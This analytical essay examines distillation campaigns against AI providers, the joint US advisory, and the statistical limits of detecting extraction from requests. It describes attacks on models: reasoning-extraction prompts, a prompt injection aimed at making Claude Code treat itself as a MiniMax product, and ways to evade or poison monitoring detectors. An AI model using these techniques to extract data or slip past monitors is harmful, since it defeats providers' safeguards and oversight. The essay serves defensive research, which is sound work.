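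At the peak, users sent an average of four such prompts each over two days. A per-account request limit low enough to catch them would also block almost everyone else. But the users all asked the model to do the same unusual thing, so in this case the text of a request did contain a recognisable sign.

It is less clear how quickly OpenAI noticed. Johnson writes that the company "first spotted" the activity on 1 July. OpenAI says only that the earliest observed activity occurred in the first week of July, which would also be true if investigators had found it later in old logs. OpenAI took almost four weeks to stop the growing campaign if it noticed on 1 July, or three or four days if it noticed only at the peak. Either delay could have been long enough for the campaign to collect useful training data. The s1 researchers trained a capable mathematics model on 1,000 selected traces, and OpenAI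 counted 16 times as many prompts in two days, although some may not have worked.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened sign-up controls, expanded network monitoring and fixed the flaw that made the extraction possible. It says other companies' models have the same weakness, and it has shared information with groups including the Frontier Model Forum. Fixing the flaw probably did more to prevent further extraction than banning the accounts, since banned users can come back under new names.

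OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. When CyberScoop asked, OpenAI said it was withholding information "for security reasons". That is reasonable, because publishing the clues would show distillers what to remove, but readers have only OpenAI's word for the attribution. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August. More than one group could evidently find the trick, so some of the 15,000 users may have had no connection to Moonshot.

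### The accusation about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, while the campaign against OpenAI was still growing. The following week Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He added that Moonshot had gone to great lengths to hide this.

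OpenAI was more cautious at that point. In an interview within days of the campaign's peak, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Either OpenAI had not yet connected the activity to Moonshot, or Brockman was not ready to say so.

OpenAI's disclosure adds almost nothing to the case that Moonshot distilled American models to train K3. Requests peaked eight days after Moonshot released K3, so whatever the operators collected then could only have helped to train a later model. Requests from the first half of July could in principle have contributed to K3, but OpenAI says there were few of them, and Moonshot would have had very little time to use the responses. The case depends on the alleged distillation of Fable, which Anthropic's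 February report came too early to cover.

### The joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI said in their September advisory that six Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory covers more companies than any provider's report. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) details the allegation against Z.AI.

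| Company | Period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agentic functions for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen listed, from the same four companies | Software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning; K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation for Qwen |
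| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, Claude Code | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agentic functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Not specified; billions of tokens |

The agencies add that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to develop its own software. MiniMax also used prompt injection (slipping instructions into the material a model reads) to try to trick the assistant into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

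The list of twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3 does not fit the dates, because at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 that February and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, and Google released its two Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring. Grok 4 came out in July, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the advisory covers, which ends in mid-2025.

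The agencies may have been thinking of later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and it released more models under the V3 name in the second half of the year. Those later releases could have used data from all twelve models, but then the advisory gives the wrong period. Either way, the list offers little support for the idea that distillation produced the original R1. The only listed models that clearly existed in time are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither writes out the kind of long reasoning traces that made R1 notable.

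Other entries contain mistakes of the same sort. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Here too, the agencies may mean a later version of M2. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", which is a nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model whose licence allows people to train on its outputs, so distilling it is not illicit.

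The advisory also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The distilled data may not have cost much. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted had produced 5,000 tokens, they would have cost about $11,000 at the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for its mid-range models in 2025. Data from other providers would add to that. The agencies' point is stronger if the cost includes what the American companies spent developing the models that produced the answers, but that is not a training cost in the usual sense.

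The accusations could still be true despite these errors, since an intelligence agency can have good evidence about who sent the traffic and still get a list of products wrong. But the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list only models, skills and approximate dates, without the evidence that connects the companies to the requests. Outsiders can check only the dates, and several are wrong. The advisory is therefore weak evidence about any particular model, and somewhat better evidence that the agencies believe the practice is widespread.

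The agencies tell providers to look for malicious prompts, accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large business. They recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because distillers deliberately divide their work among them. They also advise providers to alter responses to suspected distillers, though they report that distillers already run quality checks to catch these changes.

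### Replies from China

The Moonshot employees who defended K3 in July, before OpenAI's disclosure, did not address the fake accounts or the metadata in Anthropic's February report.

In its July statement, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both positions can be true, since a company can distil its own models or open ones, but the second would also be a natural defence for someone who expected a denial to fail. The ministry's September reply to the joint advisory added that the accusations had no legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

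Neither reply addresses particular accounts, payments or dates. Those details are easy to avoid because the accusers have kept most of their evidence private. A company can't be expected to explain metadata it has never seen, and outsiders can't tell whether it could. The advisory's chronology is an exception, because anyone can compare it with public release dates.

### Signals in the text and outside it

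In Google's and OpenAI's cases, the text of the requests was a useful clue because it included attempts to extract hidden reasoning. In Anthropic's cases, the text showed what the distillers wanted, but most of the evidence that linked the accounts and identified the companies came from outside the text, where a model that answers requests one at a time would not normally see it.

| Campaign | Text of the requests | Everything else | When the provider noticed |
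|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, against Claude | Requests to write out the reasoning behind finished answers; grading; alternatives to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata traced to researchers | Not stated |
| Moonshot, against Claude | Focus on agents, coding and vision; later, attempts to reconstruct reasoning | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff | Not stated |
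| MiniMax, against Claude | Focus on agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing against product plans, rapid switch to a new model | While active, before MiniMax released its model |
| Unnamed sender, against Gemini | Instruction about the language of the model's thinking; wide range of tasks | None reported | "In real time", with no timescale |
| July campaign against OpenAI, partly attributed to people linked to Moonshot | Attempts to make hidden reasoning visible | Thousands of users sending the same pattern; no published evidence for the link to Moonshot | Between 1 and 28 July |

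## Why a single request does not reveal its purpose

Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for transparent reasoning. A finance department that has to justify its figures to an auditor could send the same prompt, and Anthropic writes that such a prompt "may seem benign on its own". Premise 1, that distillation requests carry a recognisable sign, holds for a single request only if it contains something the finance department would not have written.

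### The same request from two senders

It is easy to construct pairs in which an honest customer and a distiller send identical text.

| Request | Honest sender | Distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Solve this problem and show every step | A teacher preparing an answer key | Trains a student model on the solution |
| Mark this answer out of ten against this rubric | A company testing its own customer-service chatbot | Uses the mark as a reward in reinforcement learning |
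| Write twenty hard physics problems with checkable answers | A researcher building a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) | Has a student model practise on the problems |
| Here are the code and the failed test; make the next change | A developer who leaves a coding agent running all night | Saves every step as an example of agentic work |

In the grading case, even the honest company might be breaking OpenAI's ban on grading for competing models, depending on what product it is building. A chatbot that tracks parcels presumably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but a general assistant might. The request contains a question, a rubric and an answer, and doesn't have to mention the product.

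The two coding requests are even more alike, because the developer and the distiller may run the same open-source agent, which writes the requests for both. The only difference is that the distiller keeps the log for training, on a computer the provider never sees.

In published extraction attacks, too, a single query can look like an honest user's. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, note that attackers take their queries from natural sources such as Wikipedia-like text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions. In one of their tests, the attacker and the honest users both ask about medicine, and the honest queries come from real conversations in the public WildChat collection. Liu and colleagues call this problem "query-level ambiguity", so they judge requests in batches.

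Sometimes a distiller's requests come from honest customers. According to Anthropic, for example, Chinese developers forwarded their own users' questions to Claude. A detector might pick up differences in language or interests between these users and Claude's usual customers, but those differences would reflect where the users live rather than whether their requests are being used for distillation.

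### What a better reader could and could not resolve

Some detection errors happen because the detector misses clues in the request. A keyword filter would not flag a grading request in which the answer to be marked repeats itself and breaks off mid-sentence. A frontier model might recognise that answer as the output of a half-trained model and infer that the sender is training one. It might also detect a layout that suits a training set, with a serial number on the problem and separate labelled fields for the answer and the reasoning.

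Benchmark researchers also number their problems, so a numbered layout only changes the odds that a request is illicit. Suppose distillers send 1% of all requests and use this layout five times as often as honest customers do. For every 5 requests with the layout that come from distillers, 99 come from honest customers, so the chance that any one of them is illicit is 5/104, or about 4.8%. A detector that estimates 4.8% has correctly used all the evidence the layout provides, and the sender is still probably honest.

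The text of a request does not show what somebody will do with the output, and that may not have been decided yet. When a reseller sells its customers' logs to a model maker, the person who typed the request had no such plan, and the reseller may not have had one at the time either. A detector would therefore miss this use even if it knew the sender's intentions.

A sender can state a purpose, but can easily lie about it. A distiller asking for worked solutions can say they are for a class of fifteen-year-olds, and would have good reason to do so if detectors gave weight to such statements.

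A more capable model can pick up clues that a simple filter misses, but greater capability does not reveal how the output will be used later. This weakens the idea that a model capable enough to be worth copying should be able to notice the copying.

### Attempts to extract hidden reasoning

Some requests are much easier to classify, such as the attempts to expose hidden reasoning in Google's and OpenAI's cases. Few honest customers have reason to make such requests, so a single one can be enough to reveal its purpose. Anthropic has built classifiers for these attempts, though its announcement includes no error rates.

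Even here, the text shows what the sender wants but not why. Security researchers look for the same weaknesses to report them, as outside researchers did with OpenAI in August. A developer whose agent has just deleted the wrong files may want to see its reasoning to find out what went wrong. But the provider hardly needs to know the purpose, because it can refuse to reveal hidden reasoning to anyone. Premise 1 is therefore true in the narrower sense that the provider can recognise a forbidden request without deciding whether the sender is a distiller.

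Milder requests are harder to classify. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, and a teacher might ask for the same thing to see how a pupil could have reached it. The requests that the Frontier Model Forum calls autograding could also come from an employer that must explain to rejected applicants how it scored them. A distiller who wants only final answers can avoid making any of these requests.

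### The limit for any detector that sees one request

Benign and attack requests overlap, which limits how accurately any detector can separate them, and we can calculate that limit exactly. Let $P_b$ and $P_a$ be the distributions of benign and attack requests, so that $P_b(x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen benign request has the text $x$. A detector that reads one request and answers yes or no can be described by the set $S$ of texts it flags. Its true positive rate is $P_a(S)$ and its false positive rate is $P_b(S)$.

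The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference that any set can produce:

$$d = \max_S \big|P_a(S) - P_b(S)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P_a(x) - P_b(x)\big|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. Since the detector's own set $S$ is one of those over which the maximum runs,

$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \le d$$

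A detector that makes some decisions at random is an average of detectors that don't, so it cannot beat the bound either.

Here is an invented example with only three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Share of benign requests | Share of attack requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Grading | 9% | 11% | +2 points |
| Extraction of hidden reasoning | 1% | 4% | +3 points |

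The absolute differences add up to 10 points, and half of that is 5 points, so $d = 0.05$. A detector that flags the last two kinds achieves the full 5-point gap that $d$ permits. It catches 15% of attack requests but wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, which is more false alarms than any provider could tolerate.

If the provider accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, then at a distance of 0.05 it can catch at most 5.1% of attack requests, whatever detector it uses. If 10,000 of a million requests are attacks, the detector finds no more than 510 of them and also flags 990 honest requests. The actual share caught may be far below this limit. In the invented example, the provider can do no better than flag a tenth of the extraction attempts at random, which catches 0.4% of attacks. It could get near 5.1% only if about 5% of attack requests were of a kind that honest customers almost never send.

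The bound depends only on the two distributions, so it is the same for a keyword filter as for the most capable model. A better detector can only get closer to it.

The 0.05 figure is only an illustration, and the true distance would vary between campaigns. It should be close to 1 for a campaign consisting only of crude extraction attempts, and could be close to 0 for one that forwards real users' questions. A distiller can reduce the distance by taking prompts from public collections such as WildChat, though the resulting data is usually less useful. A provider can increase it by giving the detector more information, such as the account's age or many requests at once.

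### Covert learning

For one class of models, a detector can fail even if it examines everything a customer has sent. The proof of this relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and builds on a technique for asking questions without revealing what one wants to know. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) developed that technique in *Covert Learning*, with outsourced drug research as their main example.

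In one thought experiment, a biologist named Alice wants to learn how a molecule's structure determines whether it binds to a protein. Anyone can watch her experiments, but she wants to be the only one who learns from them. In model extraction, Alice is the person copying the model, each experiment is a request, and the provider's monitor is the observer.

Covert learning has to meet two conditions. First, Alice must end up with a model nearly as good as the best one in the class she is considering. Second, an efficient program, given only random examples and no information about her aim, must be able to forge a record of her queries and the responses that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. An observer therefore learns nothing from the real record that it could not have learned from random examples, even if it has other information about the function, as a provider has about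 its own model. Covert learning is useful only where random examples are not enough to learn the function but chosen queries are, since otherwise the observer could learn the function as well.

Canetti and Karchmer hide each query by adding a mask to it. Inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and addition works bit by bit with $1+1=0$. In their simplest case, the unknown function $f$ adds up the bits in certain secret positions. The learner first obtains random examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their answers. She picks some of them with secret bits $s_i$, adds them to the query $q$ that she really wants to ask, and flips a few bits at random, which is the noise $e$:

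$$q' = q + \sum_i s_i x_i + e$$

She sends $q'$. Because $f$ of a sum is the sum of the $f$ values,

$$f(q') = f(q) + \sum_i s_i f(x_i) + f(e)$$

She knows the middle term and can remove it. Suppose $f$ adds the second and third bits, and she wants $f(0100)$. Her random examples are 1010, with the answer 1, and 0111, with the answer 0. She adds both to 0100, flips the last bit, and gets 1000. The model returns 0 for 1000. She adds the known answers, 1 and 0, to the model's answer and gets 1, the correct value of $f(0100)$.

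The flipped bit did no harm here because $f$ ignores the last position. At other times the noise makes the decoded answer wrong, but the learner can still recover the function if the noise is low enough. For decision trees, which classify an input through a branching series of questions, she combines all the responses instead of decoding each one.

The monitor sees 1010, 0111 and 1000. With four bits, it could find the mask by trying every combination. With a large enough $n$, it would have to solve a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). The task in LPN is to recover secret bits from many sums of those bits, some of them wrong, or just to distinguish the sums from random bits. If no efficient algorithm can do this, the masked queries look like random strings to the monitor, however many it collects.

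### Karchmer's theorem

In 2023, Ari Karchmer used this technique to prove a limit on defences that try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if it lets benign clients use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and stops them from copying the model.

Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness, if a polynomial-size decision tree can compute the protected model. (Polynomial size means the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits.) The proof assumes that the learning parity with noise problem is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms. The attack treats the defence as a black box and can fix all its queries in advance.

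"Efficient" here covers anything that runs in polynomial time, which includes any monitor a company could afford to run. So for these models, replacing a simple monitor with a far more capable one would not help. The total variation bound limits how much evidence a detector can get from one request, while Karchmer's theorem applies to whole sets of requests, which may well contain evidence of copying that would take too long to find.

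### Whether the assumption still stands

Some LPN algorithms are already faster than brute force. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) notes that trying every secret takes time $2^n$, while a method from 2003 takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ and needs about that many equations. Subexponential hardness requires only that the time exceed $2^{n^c}$ for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The 2003 method does not contradict this, since $n/\log n$ eventually outgrows $n^c$ for any such $c$.

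In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow stresses that the algorithm does not speed up hard problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

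LPN seems to be such a problem. Each equation involves about half of the $n$ secret bits, so a straightforward translation adds about $n/2$ variables per equation, for a total proportional to $n^2$. OpenAI's algorithm would then take longer than trying every secret. Even with a translation that added no variables, the running time would still be far above $2^{n^c}$, so the algorithm would not refute the assumption behind Karchmer's theorem.

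The cryptographic results of November 2026 concern learning with errors, a problem related to LPN that uses larger numbers instead of bits. Anthropic found a fast quantum algorithm for some versions that have extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no improvement in classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems, or in quantum attacks on the unstructured ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. The LPN problem that Canetti and Karchmer use has random equations without the extra algebraic structure.

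Others have tried to extend the October method to cryptography. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote when prompted by Smart, a cryptographer. The derivation covers structured versions of learning with errors under explicit assumptions, and the paper disclaims any practical attack.

Nobody has refuted or proved the assumption that LPN is hard. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe it as foundational in cryptography, and say it is a central open question whether LPN's hardness can be based on the worst-case hardness of a problem. A long record of failed attacks is also less reassuring now that the exponential time hypothesis has been refuted. Covert learning also needs decision trees to be hard to learn from random examples. *Hardness of Learning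 Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) derives such hardness from learning with errors, which gives covert learning some support, but the masks would still depend on LPN.

One of Canetti and Karchmer's constructions hides the queries without such an assumption, but works only for functions that depend on very few of their input bits. The learner starts with random examples that the monitor has never seen. She takes one, flips a random bit and asks for the new answer. If the answer changes, that bit matters. The monitor sees only the altered string, which is as random as any other. A distiller could get such private examples through a second account that the provider can't link to the first. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, later showed that covert learning is also possible without computational assumptions in some quantum settings.

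### Why the theorem does not transfer to language models

Karchmer's theorem covers models that give a string of bits a simple classification and that a fairly small decision tree can reproduce. A language model turns text into more text, and there is no reason to think a small tree could reproduce one.

The disguise wouldn't work either, because masked queries are hard to spot only if honest customers also send random strings. Written out as text, masked queries would be gibberish that even a crude filter could flag. Karchmer extended the technique to inputs whose bits are not equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the bits must still be independent of one another, and the words in a sentence are not. Decoding would also be difficult, because it relies on $f$ of a sum being the sum of the $f$ values, or on similar algebra. There is no obvious way to scramble a request for a legal argument, send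 it to a chatbot and unscramble the reply.

Besides observing queries, providers can check payment details, which the theorem leaves out, or alter their responses. Canetti and Karchmer address altered responses with a learner who mixes in test queries whose answers she already knows. The intermediary can't tell these from the other queries, so it can't keep giving false answers without being caught. A distiller can easily adapt this method to language models by including a few mathematics problems with known solutions.

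The most important difference is that covert learning is for situations in which random examples teach too little, whereas language models can learn a good deal from ordinary examples. The student in the s1 experiment improved even when it trained on randomly chosen problems. A distiller can therefore hide without cryptography by sending the kind of request that honest customers send. Karchmer's framework offers a way to prove a model secure, but only if nobody can learn the model from benign-looking queries, and that condition seems at least partly false for language models. However, carefully selected problems helped the s1 student more than twice as much as randomly chosen ones, so a distiller who sends only ordinary requests will probably need to send more of them.

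## Detecting a campaign from many requests together

Premise 2 is that the traffic as a whole provides evidence of distillation that a single request lacks. A finance department and a distiller might send the same prompt once, but they are unlikely to send the same thousand prompts. Basic statistics supports the premise if the provider knows which requests belong together.

### Why pooling helps

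In the invented traffic used earlier to illustrate total variation distance, 10% of benign requests and 15% of attack requests were unusual, meaning they were not ordinary questions. One unusual request is weak evidence of distillation. But suppose a provider counts the unusual requests among 1,500 that it knows came from one source. An honest source would send about 150 and a distiller about 225. If the provider raises an alarm at 188, it flags about 0.1% of honest sources and catches more than 99% of distillers. With only 100 requests, it would have to set the alarm at 21 to keep the same false positive rate, and would catch about 7% of distillers.

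The gap between the two expected counts grows in proportion to the number of requests $n$, while chance variation grows only with its square root. If $p$ is the benign share of unusual requests and $\delta$ is the difference between the two shares, the gap measured in standard deviations is

$$\frac{n\delta}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{p(1-p)}}$$

This is 1.7 for 100 requests and 6.5 for 1,500.

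The calculation treats every honest source as a random sample of all honest traffic, which overstates how well the detector works. A company that grades essays sends almost nothing but grading requests, so its traffic also differs greatly from the average. With enough requests, a detector can tell that a source is unusual, but many honest sources are unusual too.

### From images to text

Detectors have judged streams of requests since at least 2019, when Juuti and colleagues published PRADA to protect image classifiers. PRADA measures how far each new image from a customer lies from that customer's earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for honest customers, but they did not for the extraction attacks of the time. In the original tests, PRADA caught every attack without a false alarm.

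PRADA's original procedure did no better than chance on text. When Liu and colleagues ran it on written requests, it flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users. SEAT, a later detector that looks for accounts sending many similar images, flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users.

### Comparing a traffic window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector evaluates a batch of requests, called a traffic window, which may come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. A small language model first turns each request into a vector (a list of numbers), and requests with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The detector then compares the window's vectors with those of past benign requests.

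For the comparison it needs a measure of similarity between two vectors $a$ and $b$, called a kernel:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. (Liu and colleagues average four kernels with different values of $\sigma$, so that the result does not depend on one choice.) The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within the benign sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. For a window $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a benign sample $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the squared MMD is

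$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

If the window contains ordinary traffic, all three averages should be about equal, say 0.4, and the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If the window's requests are more like one another (0.6) than like benign requests (0.3), and the average among benign requests is still 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4.

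The detector sets its threshold using only benign traffic, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. This is useful because a new campaign may not resemble earlier ones. The detector computes a score for each of 1,000 pairs of benign batches and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. It then scores each new window against 20 benign batches and raises an alarm if the average score exceeds the threshold.

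Liu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, although a 95th-percentile threshold should produce about 5%. This is probably because they set the threshold using single scores but apply it to an average of 20 scores, which varies less. When they scored each window against one benign batch instead of 20, false alarms rose to 5.3%.

### Results on simulated attacks

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of an attack with benign traffic, using windows of 1,500 requests. Some windows contained only attack requests, and others mixed attack and benign requests. They also adapted six older methods for comparison. The table gives the percentage of windows each method flagged, averaged over the 14 pairings.

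| Method | No attack requests | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 95.4 |
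| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

The methods ran at different false positive rates, so the table gives no clear ranking at 5%. Mahalanobis distance catches more attacks at that level, but it flags one benign window in seven. At 10% and above, MMD is clearly better.

The results behind the 59.0% average also vary widely between pairings. When 5% of the requests in a window were attacks, MMD caught every window in two pairings but only 4% of windows in the two hardest, where the attackers sent text derived from Wikipedia and the honest users asked reading-comprehension questions. At 10%, it still caught only between half and two-thirds of windows in those two pairings.

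Dilution weakens detection so much because the squared MMD falls with the square of the attackers' share. A window that would score 0.4 if it were all attack traffic has an expected score of only 0.001 at a 5% share. A larger window helps because random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the window's size, so halving the attackers' share calls for about four times as many requests. In a test on five of the pairings, Liu and colleagues caught 1.2% of windows with a 5% attack share when each window held 100 requests, and 74.4% when it held 1,500.

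### Evasion and contaminated records

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose requests that look more like honest ones. Liu and colleagues tested two ways to do this in an attack on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method and 78% with the other. At shares of 10% or more, it stayed at 100%. The stolen model's accuracy also dropped from 76% to 67%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the attacker lost roughly a third of the stolen model's advantage over guessing.

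Contaminating the detector's record of past traffic did much more damage. The detector relies on that record being benign, so Liu and colleagues mixed attack requests into it and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack requests in the record | Benign windows flagged | 5% attack windows flagged | 10% attack windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
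| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If 5% of the reference traffic comes from attacks, the detector treats that share as normal and flags clean traffic for lacking it. A provider may have trouble finding clean reference traffic if rivals have been distilling its models since 2024. It could use older logs, but customers' interests have changed since then.

The simulated attacks also differ from current distillation. Three of the four attack methods date from 2020 to 2023, and the fourth, from 2026, extracts medical knowledge. None collects reasoning traces, grades or records of an agent at work. An agent's request can include tens of thousands of tokens of code and earlier steps, while the small model that produces the vectors accepts at most 512 tokens. In most pairings, the benign traffic was a single narrow task, such as classifying film reviews, but a company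 that sells a general assistant has no such uniform traffic to compare against.

### Real conversations

Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tested MMD under harder conditions in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Khilar used the WildChat logs of real chatbot conversations, treated each internet address as an account, and looked at one week of traffic at a time. Khilar added a campaign to some of the weeks. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none busier than an ordinary user, to send a total of about 1,640 questions from a public mathematics dataset. Detectors that judged accounts separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns. MMD caught 60%, but it also raised alarms in 11.6% of the weeks without a campaign, although Khilar had set its false-alarm rate to 1%.

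The two studies' false positive rates differ so much at least partly because they chose benign traffic differently. Liu and colleagues split a single pool at random, so the record and the test windows had the same mix of topics. In WildChat, the topics change from week to week. Honest users also send similar requests at the same time, for example when hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline. Khilar calls this benign coordination and argues that a detector can pick out a campaign only when no group of honest users looks more unusual that week. A larger window does not remove this variation, because it isn't random noise.

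Khilar's best detector looks for accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same direction. It represents the topics of each account's requests as a vector and measures the direction in which that vector departs from the previous month's traffic, ignoring the size of the departure. This makes it harder for a distiller to evade detection by padding every account with ordinary questions, which is easy to do but shrinks each account's departure without changing its direction. On 17 later weeks that Khilar had set aside for one final test, the detector caught every unpadded mathematics campaign and 50% to 96% of those that were half padding, depending on the set-up. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 1.9%.

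Those results have severe limits. The campaign's accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in most test windows, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that kept false alarms low and still caught campaigns. When a campaign grew slowly and so entered the record of normal traffic, the best detector's success fell from 98% to 32%. That detector responds to groups of accounts that share an unusual interest, so in every week of the final test it also flagged honest teams that ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts.

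Like Liu and colleagues, Khilar found that evading detection could reduce how much a student model learned. A small student that knew little mathematics gained 10.4 points on a test from 3,000 exchanges of an easily detected campaign, but at most 4.4 points from a campaign that escaped every detector. A student that already had the skill and needed only to learn the answer format gained 9.8 points from 100 examples, and padding did not reduce its gain. A rival AI company's model may often resemble the second student more than the first, as the model in the s1 experiment did, so such a company could stay hidden with little loss in what its model learns.

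Outsiders cannot settle these questions with real campaigns, because providers have not published labelled attack traffic. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, points out that publishing it would embarrass providers, expose them to lawsuits and show attackers what detectors look for. Providers' own labels may not help much either. Lee simulated an AI service with several kinds of abuse and trained a detector that scored 0.993 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and true positive rate. The same detector scored 0.313 when judged against the incomplete and mistaken labels that a real safety team would have. The first score is high partly because the simulation was easy, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about any error rate that a provider calculates from its own investigations.

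### Requests per account

A provider that monitors each account separately can use these methods only if the account sends enough requests. For several disclosed campaigns, the average number of requests per account can be compared with Liu and colleagues' window of 1,500 requests. Khilar takes the figures for Alibaba's accounts and for the relay, an operation that forwarded customers' requests, from Anthropic's September report.

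| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts or users | Average each | Windows of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, against Claude | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | 0.4 |
| Alibaba, against Claude, three months | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 | 29 |
| Relay of customers' requests to Claude, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 0.04 |
| July campaign against OpenAI, two peak days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.003 |

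Alibaba's accounts were busy enough to judge one at a time. The average account in the other three rows falls short of a single window, and OpenAI's users fall short by a factor of nearly 400. (In OpenAI's case the requests themselves were distinctive, so it didn't need a window.)

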